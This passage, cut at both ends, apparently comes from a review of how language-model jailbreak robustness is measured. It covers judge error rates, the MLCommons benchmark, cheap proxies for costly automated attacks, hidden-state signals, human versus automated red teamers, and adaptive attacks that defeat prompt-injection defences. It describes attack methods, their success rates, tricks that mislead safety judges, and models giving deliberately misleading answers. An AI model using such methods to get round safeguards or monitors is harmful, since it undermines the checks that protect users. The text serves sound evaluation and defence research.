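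Gao also took answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful content unchanged. At least one of four such additions changed the verdict in 57 to 100% of cases for the language models but only 3.4% for the classifier. An opening apology alone changed between 39 and 88% of the language models' verdicts. Judges with this weakness would underestimate the ASR of a model that tends to apologise before complying. But when Gao used the classifier's internal parameters to search for text that would mislead it, 21 of 30 verdicts changed.

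Larger and more recent judges also miss many successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests models on topics such as biological weapons and hacking, used three automated evaluators together and compared their verdicts with 600 human labels. The evaluators flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. False positive rates differed little between models, at 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 3% for each of the others. The evaluators missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security. Ignoring false positives, a true attack success rate of 30% would therefore be measured as about 20% in biology and 27% in cyber security.

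A judge's error rates also may not carry over to a new study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined changes in the attacks, the models and the data, and Gao cites it as showing that judges agree less with human labels under each kind of change. The paper also points to models that give harmful-sounding but deliberately misleading answers, which safety classifiers misclassify.

### Harmful answers that don't work

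In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 154 misleading answers of this kind, in which a model had deliberately given a plausible but wrong answer to a harmful request. The researchers ran five existing judging methods, all with the same underlying language model, and added their own, SEAV, which breaks an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order.

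| Method | Wrong answers counted as successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES (another step-by-step method) | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a good fake can score well. In a second test, Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and reordered the steps so that the procedures no longer worked. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had counted as successes, compared with 61.0% for SEAV and 71.9% for the plain language-model judge. However, the plain judge also changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the new order still worked.

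The researchers then applied SEAV to answers that earlier studies had labelled as successes. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers. These percentages depend on the accuracy of SEAV, which still accepted two-fifths of the deliberately wrong answers. Wu and colleagues did not individually verify that the 154 answers were wrong, however, so some of SEAV's apparent errors may be correct judgements.

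SEAV also uses a stricter definition of success. A developer who wants the model to refuse should count a confident but useless recipe as a failure of the safeguard, while someone estimating real-world harm should not. Wu and colleagues accept both definitions and offer SEAV as an addition to refusal tests. But two ASRs based on different definitions do not meet Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, even if both judges make no errors.

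### Do model rankings survive?

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how the judge and the number of tries affect rankings. It ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each and three ways of judging. The simplest judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria.

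The judges ranked the attacks very differently. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of any attack by the phrase test, 96.0%, but the lowest by StrongREJECT's criteria, 2.7%. The researchers checked 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The ranking of two other attacks reversed when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of tries. Under the original procedure, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one based on fictional scenarios. After the change, the rates were 16% and 66%.

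However, the three models stay in the same order under every judge when success rates are averaged over all eight attacks. The averages below come from the published success rates.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

This is limited reassurance, because rankings of only three models can match by luck and these three differ greatly in robustness. The ranking is also less stable for single attacks. Against PAIR, an attack in which one language model refines prompts for another, Llama 2 was the weakest of the three by the classifier (60%) and the strongest by StrongREJECT's criteria (8%). Averaging over many attacks seems to reduce the judge's influence on the ranking.

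Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 each of the 50 undisguised requests 100 times, at the default temperature of Ollama, a popular program for running models. With one answer per request, the ASR had been 0% according to all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% by the phrase test, 80% by the classifier and 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria. An informal check by hand found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. Repetition therefore exposed a real weakness, but the phrase test's rate was more than twice the rate found by hand.

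The choice of attack can change which of two models appears more robust, even when the requests and the judge stay the same. In Fang and colleagues' test of 30 attacks on ten models, attacks that adapt to the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time against GPT-4 and 26.8% against the newer GPT-5.1. Attacks that send many independent variants succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4 and 50.9% against GPT-5.1. Individual attacks on GPT-5.1 had success rates from 0 to 94%.

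There is less evidence on how changing the prompt set affects results. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small models with 70 harmful questions and report consistent results on five other sets. However, they checked these sets only with undisguised requests, so the check doesn't show whether rankings under attack would also hold.

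Re-implementing an attack may affect its success rate less than the other choices do, if everything else stays the same. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from the original papers and, where available, the code. When they matched each paper's requests, model, judge and procedure, the new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in that average, and it doesn't measure whether the order of models stays the same.

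An ASR also leaves out properties that might change a ranking. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add measures such as stability across repeated runs and how well an attack transfers to other models. They report that conclusions from the wider set of measures often contradict those from ASR alone.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has tried to control all these choices in one procedure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The researchers first put about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models. For each kind of harm, they selected the requests that had drawn at least two unsafe answers, then kept the 75 of these that the most models had handled safely. Two people then picked 24 that were clearly harmful and easy to disguise.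 This selection avoids many harmless requests, but an overly strict judge could still have mislabelled the two answers counted as unsafe.

Each model receives every request as written and in one or more versions disguised by known attacks. The main measure, the *Resilience Gap*, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers to disguised ones. Pairing the requests also removes part of the judge's error. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for plain and disguised requests, the measured gap is $(t-f)$ times the true gap, so false positives no longer add to it. They still distort the gap if the judge's error rates differ on disguised requests, which is likely given the evidence from *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

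Under a written standard, each answer gets two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. An answer that condemns an act but still explains how to do it can therefore score differently on the two questions. Separate rules for each kind of harm turn the scores into a verdict. Several language models do the scoring, and the researchers calibrate them against human labels. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret to stop developers from training against the test.

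Across the eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models averaged a gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may not have understood the disguised requests, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Errors by the judge are another possibility.

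The gap alone isn't enough to rank models by safety. A model whose rate of unsafe answers rises from 30% to 33% under attack has a smaller gap than one whose rate rises from 1% to 10%, but it gives more than three times as many unsafe answers under attack. MLCommons therefore publishes a grade as well. Maple and colleagues report that the judges tend to flag safe answers as unsafe and that the judges' error rate is still above target. Partly for this reason, they don't publish each model's results by type of harm.

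Some faults remain in the choice of attacks. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack that succeeded most often against three development models. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, was also one of the eight models tested, and it helped write the prompts for one attack. They disclose the overlap and calculate that removing that attack would not change Qwen2.5-7B's grade.

### Human labels and human attackers

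In the MLCommons benchmark, people chose requests and labelled answers, but nobody freely attacked the eight models to provide a success rate to compare with the scores. The other three benchmarks similarly used people to check whether their judges recognise harmful answers. None of the four appears to have been validated by comparing its ranking of models with the results of live human attackers, although people have since attacked models using HarmBench's requests.

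Human labels can show that a judge counts successes correctly among the answers it receives, but not what answers a person would have obtained with another approach. In the MLCommons threat model, the attacker sends one prepared prompt and, unlike a person in a chat window, cannot adapt to the reply.

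## Cheap tests as predictors of expensive automated attacks

Sending a model one prepared prompt takes about a second. An automated attack that searches for a prompt suited to that model can take half an hour on a high-end graphics processor for a single harmful request, which is too slow for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examined whether three tests that need much less computation could predict the results of such attacks.

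### The simulated attacker and the three tests

As their standard, Beyer and colleagues used a simulated attacker that combines six published attacks.

| Attack | Where its prompts come from | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | The model's gradients guide changes to a string of added text | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A separate model, trained on GCG's results, writes such strings | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates that people wrote | 112 |
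| AutoDAN | A program mutates and recombines human-written templates | 100 |
| BEAST | A program extends the added text piece by piece | 40 |
| PAIR | One language model refines prompts for another | 25 |

Each model received all 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, which came to more than seven million attempts across 33 open models. A request counted as broken if any prompt succeeded, and a prompt succeeded only if two judge programs both labelled the model's answer harmful.

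The simplest test is *direct asking*, in which the tester sends the harmful request as written and judges one answer. For a *started answer*, the tester also supplies the opening words of a compliant reply, and the model continues from there. Some commercial services allowed this at the time. The third test, *internal perturbation*, uses the fact that a language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The tester adjusts those numbers by following the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. The adjusted numbers may not correspond to any text, so the tester can't send them through a chat window and needs a copy of the model.

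Beyer and colleagues compared each test's success rate with the simulated attacker's across six model families. The table includes a second measure of agreement, Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Test | Time per request | Rank correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct asking | 1 second | 0.94 | 0.83 |
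| Internal perturbation | 5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Started answer | 1 second | 0.79 | 0.61 |

If there are few ties, a $\tau$ of 0.83 means that direct asking orders about 92% of pairs correctly, compared with about 81% for started answers. The simulated attacker took 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100 processor, or six days per model for all 300 requests. Direct asking took five minutes per model, and internal perturbation took 25 minutes.

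Direct asking also did well in narrower comparisons. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, its rank correlation was at least as high as either other test's. Beyer and colleagues also applied *circuit breakers*, a form of safety training, to one Llama 3 model for between 1 and 300 steps. Direct asking ranked the resulting versions best, although all three tests tracked the improvement. A developer could use such a test to decide when to stop training, then run the compute-intensive attacks only on the final candidates.

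### Good rankings, poor forecasts

Direct asking predicts how models rank by the simulated attacker's success rate much better than it predicts the rate itself. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of direct requests, and the exceptions were so weak that the simulated attacker succeeded on nearly every request. Beyer and colleagues describe the linear correlation across families as small, and it was only 0.62 among the Llama 3 variants. Internal perturbation and started answers had higher linear correlations at every number of prompts. The abstract gives a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94, but 0.87 cannot be the linear correlation for direct asking across families. The abstract of the workshop version gives 0.86 and 0.97.

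A simplified calculation shows why the forecast is poor. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of complying each time it receives any harmful request, however the request is disguised. After 727 independent tries at each request, the expected share of requests it has complied with at least once would be $1-(1-p)^{727}$.

| Direct success rate | Broken after 727 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 30% |
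| 0.1% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 5% | over 99.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, but nearly all the variation in the outcome occurs at direct rates below 0.5%, which a test with 300 requests can barely measure. Above 0.5%, the direct rate can rise tenfold with almost no change in the outcome.

The tries in a real attack are not independent, and more tries don't raise the success rate if a model always answers the same few requests and always refuses the rest. Predicting the success rate after many tries therefore requires knowing something about how the chance of success varies between requests. This can't be measured from one answer per request.

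One way to measure the variation between requests is to run the attack a few times on each one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a distribution to the results of such a test and extrapolates to many tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which ran up to 10,000 altered versions of each prompt, found that the variation between requests followed the same families of curves in all the models it tested. The average and spread differed between models, so a developer would still have to measure them for each new model.

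### When every model scores zero

A low direct success rate is also hard to measure. If a model complies with 1% of direct requests, a test of 50 randomly chosen requests finds no failures 61% of the time, and a test of 300 finds none 5% of the time. If a second model complies with 0.1%, both models score zero on 50 requests 58% of the time, in which case the test cannot distinguish them. With 300 requests, this happens only 4% of the time.

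Beyer and colleagues found the same dependence on sample size. Internal perturbation ranked the models better than direct asking with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. It does better on small samples because it succeeds often enough to give a usable rate even on robust models. They expect direct asking to need more requests as models become more robust. If a model complies with 0.1% of requests, a tester needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one second per request, that takes under an hour, but most benchmarks contain only a few hundred requests.

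Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example of the floor effect in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. None of their seven open models complied with any of 50 direct requests. An attack that uses the model's word probabilities then succeeded on 2% of the requests against Llama 2 7B, 14% against Llama 2 13B, and between 88% and 98% against the other five.

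The same experiments show that a robustness ranking may hold for only one model setup. Park and colleagues kept the attack prompts fixed and added a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that described a personality. With a conscientious personality, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B but stayed at 14% on Llama 2 13B, so the smaller model became the less robust of the two. Direct requests still never succeeded under any personality, so testing with them would not have revealed the change.

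### Limits of the comparison

The simulated attacker used fixed templates written by people, but no live person took part. The correlation of 0.94 shows only that direct asking predicts the results of six automated attacks with fixed settings. People have broken some of the same kinds of defence over several turns of conversation, so the correlation with human results could be much lower.

The models were also small and closely related. Beyer and colleagues describe them as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, although the list includes Phi-4, which has 14 billion. They name 24 released models, six of them built on Mistral 7B. The other models tested are versions of one Llama 3 model saved at different points in training. If the 0.94 correlation came from 24 independent models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.97. If models in the same family were so alike that each of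 the six families counted as one model, the interval would run from 0.54 to 0.99. The right interval is probably somewhere between these. Either way, the gap between 0.94 for direct asking and 0.90 for internal perturbation is too small to establish which is the better proxy.

Some of the agreement may come from the shared method. The cheap tests and the simulated attacker used the same 300 requests and the same judges, so if the judges mistake one model's harmless answers for harmful ones, that model looks weaker on both measures. The simulated attacker is especially sensitive to false positives because it draws on 727 answers per request. If the judges wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, 52% of requests would appear broken. Requiring two judges to agree makes this less likely. A stricter validation would use different requests and judges for the cheap tests than for the simulated attacker.

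### Other and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the whole comparison on frontier models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) partly supports the ranking result with a smaller test. It tested seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 50 direct requests and 50 prompts for each of four kinds of disguise. Mistral-7B complied with 46% of the direct requests, two models complied with 4%, and the other four complied with none. Averaged over the four disguises, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against Mistral-7B, 36 to 38% against the two models that complied with 4% of direct requests, and 22 to 33% against the other four. The rank correlation between direct compliance and average attack success, calculated from the published rates, is 0.90.

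That agreement depends on counting partly harmful answers as successes. When only fully harmful answers count, the overall rates fall to between 0.4% and 8.8% for every model except Llama-3-8B. Phi-4 and Gemma 2, which had refused all direct requests, then appear weaker than the two models that had complied with 4% of them.

Newer models are more likely to show almost no harmful behaviour on a cheap test. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), language models attacked nine others, including Claude 4 Sonnet, in ten-turn conversations. Sending the same harmful requests directly, without the conversation, produced hardly any harmful behaviour in any of the nine, so those results were of little use for ranking them.

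*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested 79 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method converts the text of each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which keeps more information than recording only whether the model complied. Two models are close together if they give similar answers to the same questions. The method then estimates a new model's attack success rate from its position among models whose rates are known.

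The researchers repeatedly set aside 29 models and used data on the other 50 to predict the success rates of those 29 on 2,622 attack prompts. The goal was to find the quarter of models with the highest rates. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect detection 1. Combining position and observed success rate scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50. With 50 prompts, counting successes alone worked almost as well.

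Questions with no harmful content also predicted attack success, about as well as a typical category of harmful questions. This approach can avoid the floor effect because two models that refuse everything harmful may still answer harmless questions differently. But it needs similar models that somebody has already attacked, and a model with a new kind of defence may have none. The study is also a weaker test of a proxy than the one by Beyer and colleagues, because it measured attack success on a static set of prompts and drew its test prompts from that same set. Helm and colleagues therefore showed that a small sample predicts the full benchmark, but did not test whether it predicts the success of a stronger attacker that adapts to each model.

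A developer who wants to rank models by putting harmful requests to them directly has to test them all together. Three studies in this area put such requests directly to a Mistral model, and the success rates were 0%, 46% and 68%.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers try to predict a jailbreak before the model generates any text. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A simple program can learn a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states along which, for example, harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The score for a prompt with hidden state $h$ is the projection $w\cdot h$. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction of this kind largely controls whether a model refuses.

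One candidate proxy is how well a model's hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts. The evidence on whether jailbreaks reduce this separation is mixed. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), a small neural network classified prompts as harmful or harmless from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of 0.98 on a test set that included disguised prompts. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) reports a large drop in separation when prompts are disguised. These results are compatible because the high AUC came from a network trained on disguised prompts, while the drop was in separation by a linear boundary.

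Even perfect separation would not guarantee a refusal, because recognising harm and refusing depend on partly different signals. *HARC* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction under three attacks. One attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the third suppressed both. A score based on either direction alone would miss some of these attacks. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), disabling only eight attention heads (components that link one part of a text to another) in a Llama 3 model raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95%, although other heads still carried a signal that the input was harmful.

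### Harmfulness scores rank successful jailbreaks too low

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones also predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They inserted a short artificial marker into the instructions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly 20 attention heads responded to it. A program trained on labelled prompts turned these responses into a harmfulness score. On new prompts from the same collection, the score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.985.

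The researchers then took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and prepared each in a plain and a disguised version. Disguise raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 5% to 27%. It also made harmful requests look safer, and the AUC for separating them from harmless ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the AUC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means that in 78% of pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the failed attack had the higher harmfulness score.

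A filter based on the score would therefore stop mostly the wrong attacks. The results below are for the disguised harmful requests, with a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts.

| | Attacks that failed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 31 | 4 |
| Let through | 42 | 23 |

The filter would have prevented only four of the 27 successful attacks. That is about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have prevented while blocking the same number of harmless prompts, but a developer who knew only that the filter blocked 35 of 100 harmful requests would overestimate its protection.

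The reversal may occur because models tend to refuse requests they identify as harmful, so the harmful requests they answer are largely those that produce a weak harmfulness signal. The high AUC comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the low AUC comes from comparing harmful prompts with each other. In a related explanation, Luo and colleagues hypothesise that disguise weakens the harmfulness signal separately from whatever governs compliance.

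Luo and colleagues repeated the test with seven stronger attacks on Llama, including GCG and PAIR. The AUC was significantly below 0.5 in six of 14 combinations of attack and judge, and significantly above it in none. The reversal was stronger on a Qwen model, but on a Mistral model the score was close to chance. Because the results share a pool of 200 requests, Luo and colleagues estimate that 23 of them carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. No human checked the labels. On the main set of 100, a second judge counted 14 successes where the first had counted 27, although the AUC was again 0.220.

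### Scores trained on outcomes

Park and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. They used one attack on Llama 2 13B and recorded the model's hidden state just before each answer, for 50 requests under six settings (no added instructions and five personalities). They then trained a classifier on these states to separate successful attacks from failed ones, which gave them a direction in the hidden-state space. Position along this direction predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.976, whether an individual attack succeeded. A setting's average position along it correlated at 0.94 with the setting's attack success rate.

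The two studies agree if we account for their different training labels. The score that failed was trained to recognise harmful prompts, while the direction that worked was trained on successes and failures. When Luo and colleagues trained a new score on outcomes, using the same internal measurements, the AUC rose from 0.220 to 0.930. The measurements therefore contained predictive information that the harmfulness score did not capture.

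Training a score on attack outcomes requires running the attack first, which saves less work, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it works on attacks it has not seen. Luo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.875 on a kind of disguise left out of training and 0.725 on a collection of more natural jailbreaks. A simple program that used only the words of those natural jailbreaks reached 0.651. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which scores trained on some kinds of attack did worse than chance on others.

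In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.61 when they replaced the personalities with 15 role instructions that users had shared online, such as "Math Teacher". The 95% interval for the 0.61 correlation is about 0.14 to 0.86. The 0.94 correlation is based on only six settings, which also supplied the training data.

These internal scores predict which prompts or settings will defeat a given model. Using them to rank different models, as direct asking does, would require a common scale, and there is little evidence of one. When Luo and colleagues computed the harmfulness score separately on three models, the scores for the same prompts correlated at only 0.42 to 0.54 between models.

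## Automated attack scores and human red teamers

If a developer is worried about human attackers, the six automated attacks that Beyer and colleagues used as their standard are themselves a proxy. Skilled red teamers are expensive, so only a few studies have tested the same defences against both people and programs. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) did so in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, working at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers. The models they tested are obsolete, but the study gives unusually full data on the human red teaming.

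### Thirty minutes in a chat window

Li and colleagues tested four defences, all built on the small model Llama 3 8B. RR is a form of the circuit-breaker training that Beyer and colleagues also used. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal signals, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. CYGNET, a closed model from the company Gray Swan, also uses circuit breakers.

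The attack goals were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The great majority of the red teamers had tested at least three frontier models before their release. They worked in an ordinary chat window, couldn't see the model's internals or word probabilities, and had up to 30 minutes per request. If one person got only a partly harmful answer, a second person started from scratch. A third did the same if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

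The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on RR, LAT and DERTA. Two of the six used the model's gradients, which the human red teamers did not have, but every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. The combined figure counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Best single program | Six programs combined | People | Average time of a human success |
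|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from the paper that introduced it, which used a partly different set of attacks. On the other three defences, human red teamers outscored the combined automated attacks by 19.6 points (DERTA) to 65.4 points (LAT).

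Differences in judging probably don't explain the gap. A person reviewed every apparent success, whether the attack was human or automated, and GPT-4o also had to classify the answer as harmful. GPT-4o rejected 6 to 12% of the human successes that reviewers had approved, so the human rates are more likely too low than too high.

### Four defences and one reversal

Li and colleagues conclude that an automated success rate is "not necessarily a proxy for robustness against human jailbreaks". Their main evidence is that CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against human ones. Human attackers' success rates against the two defences differ by almost 19 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 240 requests.

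Yet across all four defences, the rank correlation between the combined automated attacks and the human red teamers is 0.8. The two rankings differ only in the order of CYGNET and RR, the two most robust defences. Four of the 24 possible orderings agree at least this well with the human ranking, so a proxy that ranked the defences at random would do as well one time in six. The data therefore cannot show whether the automated attacks are a good proxy or a useless one.

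The correlation also depends on when a conversation ends. On its public chat page, CYGNET cuts the user off once it detects harmful content, but the version the red teamers used let them continue. The 70.4% figure includes only successes before the point where the public page would have cut them off. Including later successes raises CYGNET's rate to 77.5%, above LAT's, and lowers the rank correlation to 0.4.

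There are other reasons to doubt the reversal. CYGNET's designers may have given it a different system prompt from the one the red teamers faced, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing its two figures directly. The red teamers' comments indicate that they attacked RR before CYGNET, so they had more practice when they attacked CYGNET. The team's membership also changed during the project, and at least six people worked on each defence.

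The study is stronger evidence against using automated scores to forecast how well human attackers will do. Automated attacks had success rates between 0 and 10% against three of the defences, while people succeeded on 52 to 75% of the requests against them. A developer could not have used any conversion factor derived from these figures to predict people's success rate against the next defence.

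Successful attacks on RR took less time on average than those on LAT or CYGNET, even though RR was the hardest defence for people to break. These averages leave out everyone who failed, a censoring problem that also affected the data on the Turin students. Counting each unbroken request as 30 minutes gives averages of 21.7 minutes for RR, 20.5 for CYGNET, 20.4 for LAT and 14.7 for DERTA, which rank the defences in the same order as the success rates. This correction is rough because it gives every request a single half-hour slot, although some requests had two or three attackers.

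### One message or a whole conversation

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, meaning more than one message and reply. Li and colleagues gave people many turns but programs only one, so the gap between them combines human skill with a wider threat model. Separating the two would require testing both people and programs under both conditions.

The remaining 8% of human successes were single messages, which amount to about 6% of all the requests that people attacked across the four defences. People limited to one message would probably have done better than that, because in the test they had no reason to compress a conversation that was working. *M2S* (2025) takes the human conversations that Li's team published and rewrites each one as a single prompt. This separates the words people found from the number of turns they took to deliver them, but it can't show whether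 people would have found those words without seeing the model's replies.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested the circuit-breaker model (RR) against an automated version of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates over the conversation. Li's team had wanted to include Crescendo, but its code was not yet public. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks in an earlier study.

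Crescendo's 54.2% is close to the 51.7% that people achieved, but the two tests differ. The Crescendo test used only ten requests, with 20 attempts at each, and counted successful attempts instead of requests. The scoring program did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers repeated five attacks by hand to check them. But a scoring error would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from 3.8%. On this defence, the number of turns seems to explain much of people's advantage.

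Automated conversation attacks have since become more elaborate. *X-Teaming* (2025) describes one that plans ten strategies for each HarmBench request, pursues each strategy for up to seven turns, and rewrites its messages when it stops making progress. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites Kritz and colleagues (2025) as showing that the most capable language-model attackers perform as well as experienced human red teamers. It also notes that people often fail to find the unnatural text strings that gradient-based attacks discover. Equal success rates therefore don't mean that people and programs find the same weaknesses.

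Any gap between people and programs also depends on how much time each gets. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested an "unlearned" model, which its developers had trained to lose dangerous knowledge of biology. The red teamers had no technical training in the field and made little progress in half an hour, so they received a total of 240 hours for 43 questions, or more than five hours per question. They beat the combined programs by 25.6 points. The programs ran at their default settings, and nobody tested how they would have performed with a comparably larger budget.

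### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the apparent robustness of published defences would remain under automated attacks that adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had earlier broken the image-classifier defences. They argued that designers of language-model defences were repeating the old mistake of testing with static attack sets, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

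The researchers selected 12 defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. In their search attack, one language model proposes new versions of earlier attempts, another scores the results, and the best attempts go into the next round, for up to 800 queries. Their reinforcement-learning attack updates the attacking model's parameters so that it produces more of what scored well. They checked the successes by hand, because such attackers often learn to get high scores without achieving the goal.

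Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The designers of Meta SecAlign, for example, had reported 2%.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
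| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | about 90% or more each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |

These rates are not comparable, because the team kept each defence's own benchmark and definition of success where it could. Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works, as the MELON result shows. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this mechanism, and 95% of the time once the attacking model had a description of it.

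Circuit breakers now have results from four kinds of attacker.

| Source | Attacker | Form of attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six programs combined | Single messages | 8.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Experienced red teamers | Conversations of up to 30 minutes | 51.7% |
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* | Automated Crescendo | Conversations | 54.2% |
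| Nasr and colleagues | Program trained against the defence | Texts revised over repeated rounds | 100% |

The last attacker, a program, scored its attempts partly by the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which the red teamers couldn't see in the chat window. It could also practise for far longer than half an hour. The program therefore wasn't necessarily more skilful than the red teamers, but its result shows that the 8.3% figure was a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do.

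### Static scores against adaptive scores

Seven of the 12 defences protect AI agents from prompt injection and can be combined with different models. Nasr and colleagues tested four models with each of these defences and with none, which gives 32 combinations. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office or travel tasks with tools such as email and reads material that an attacker may have altered. For each combination, they published the success rates of AgentDojo's standard static attack and their own search attack. Each range below covers one model's eight set-ups.

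| Model | Static attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–30% | 71–100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–35% | 61–100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 0–6% | 64–99% |

Across the 32 combinations, the rank correlation between the static and search rates is 0.75, but nearly all of it comes from the difference between the 12 combinations with a static rate of zero and the other 20. The 12 tended to be harder for the search attack, although its success rate on them still ranged from 47 to 89%. Among the other 20, the correlation is only 0.28. For example, Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting had a static rate of 1% and a search rate of 99%.

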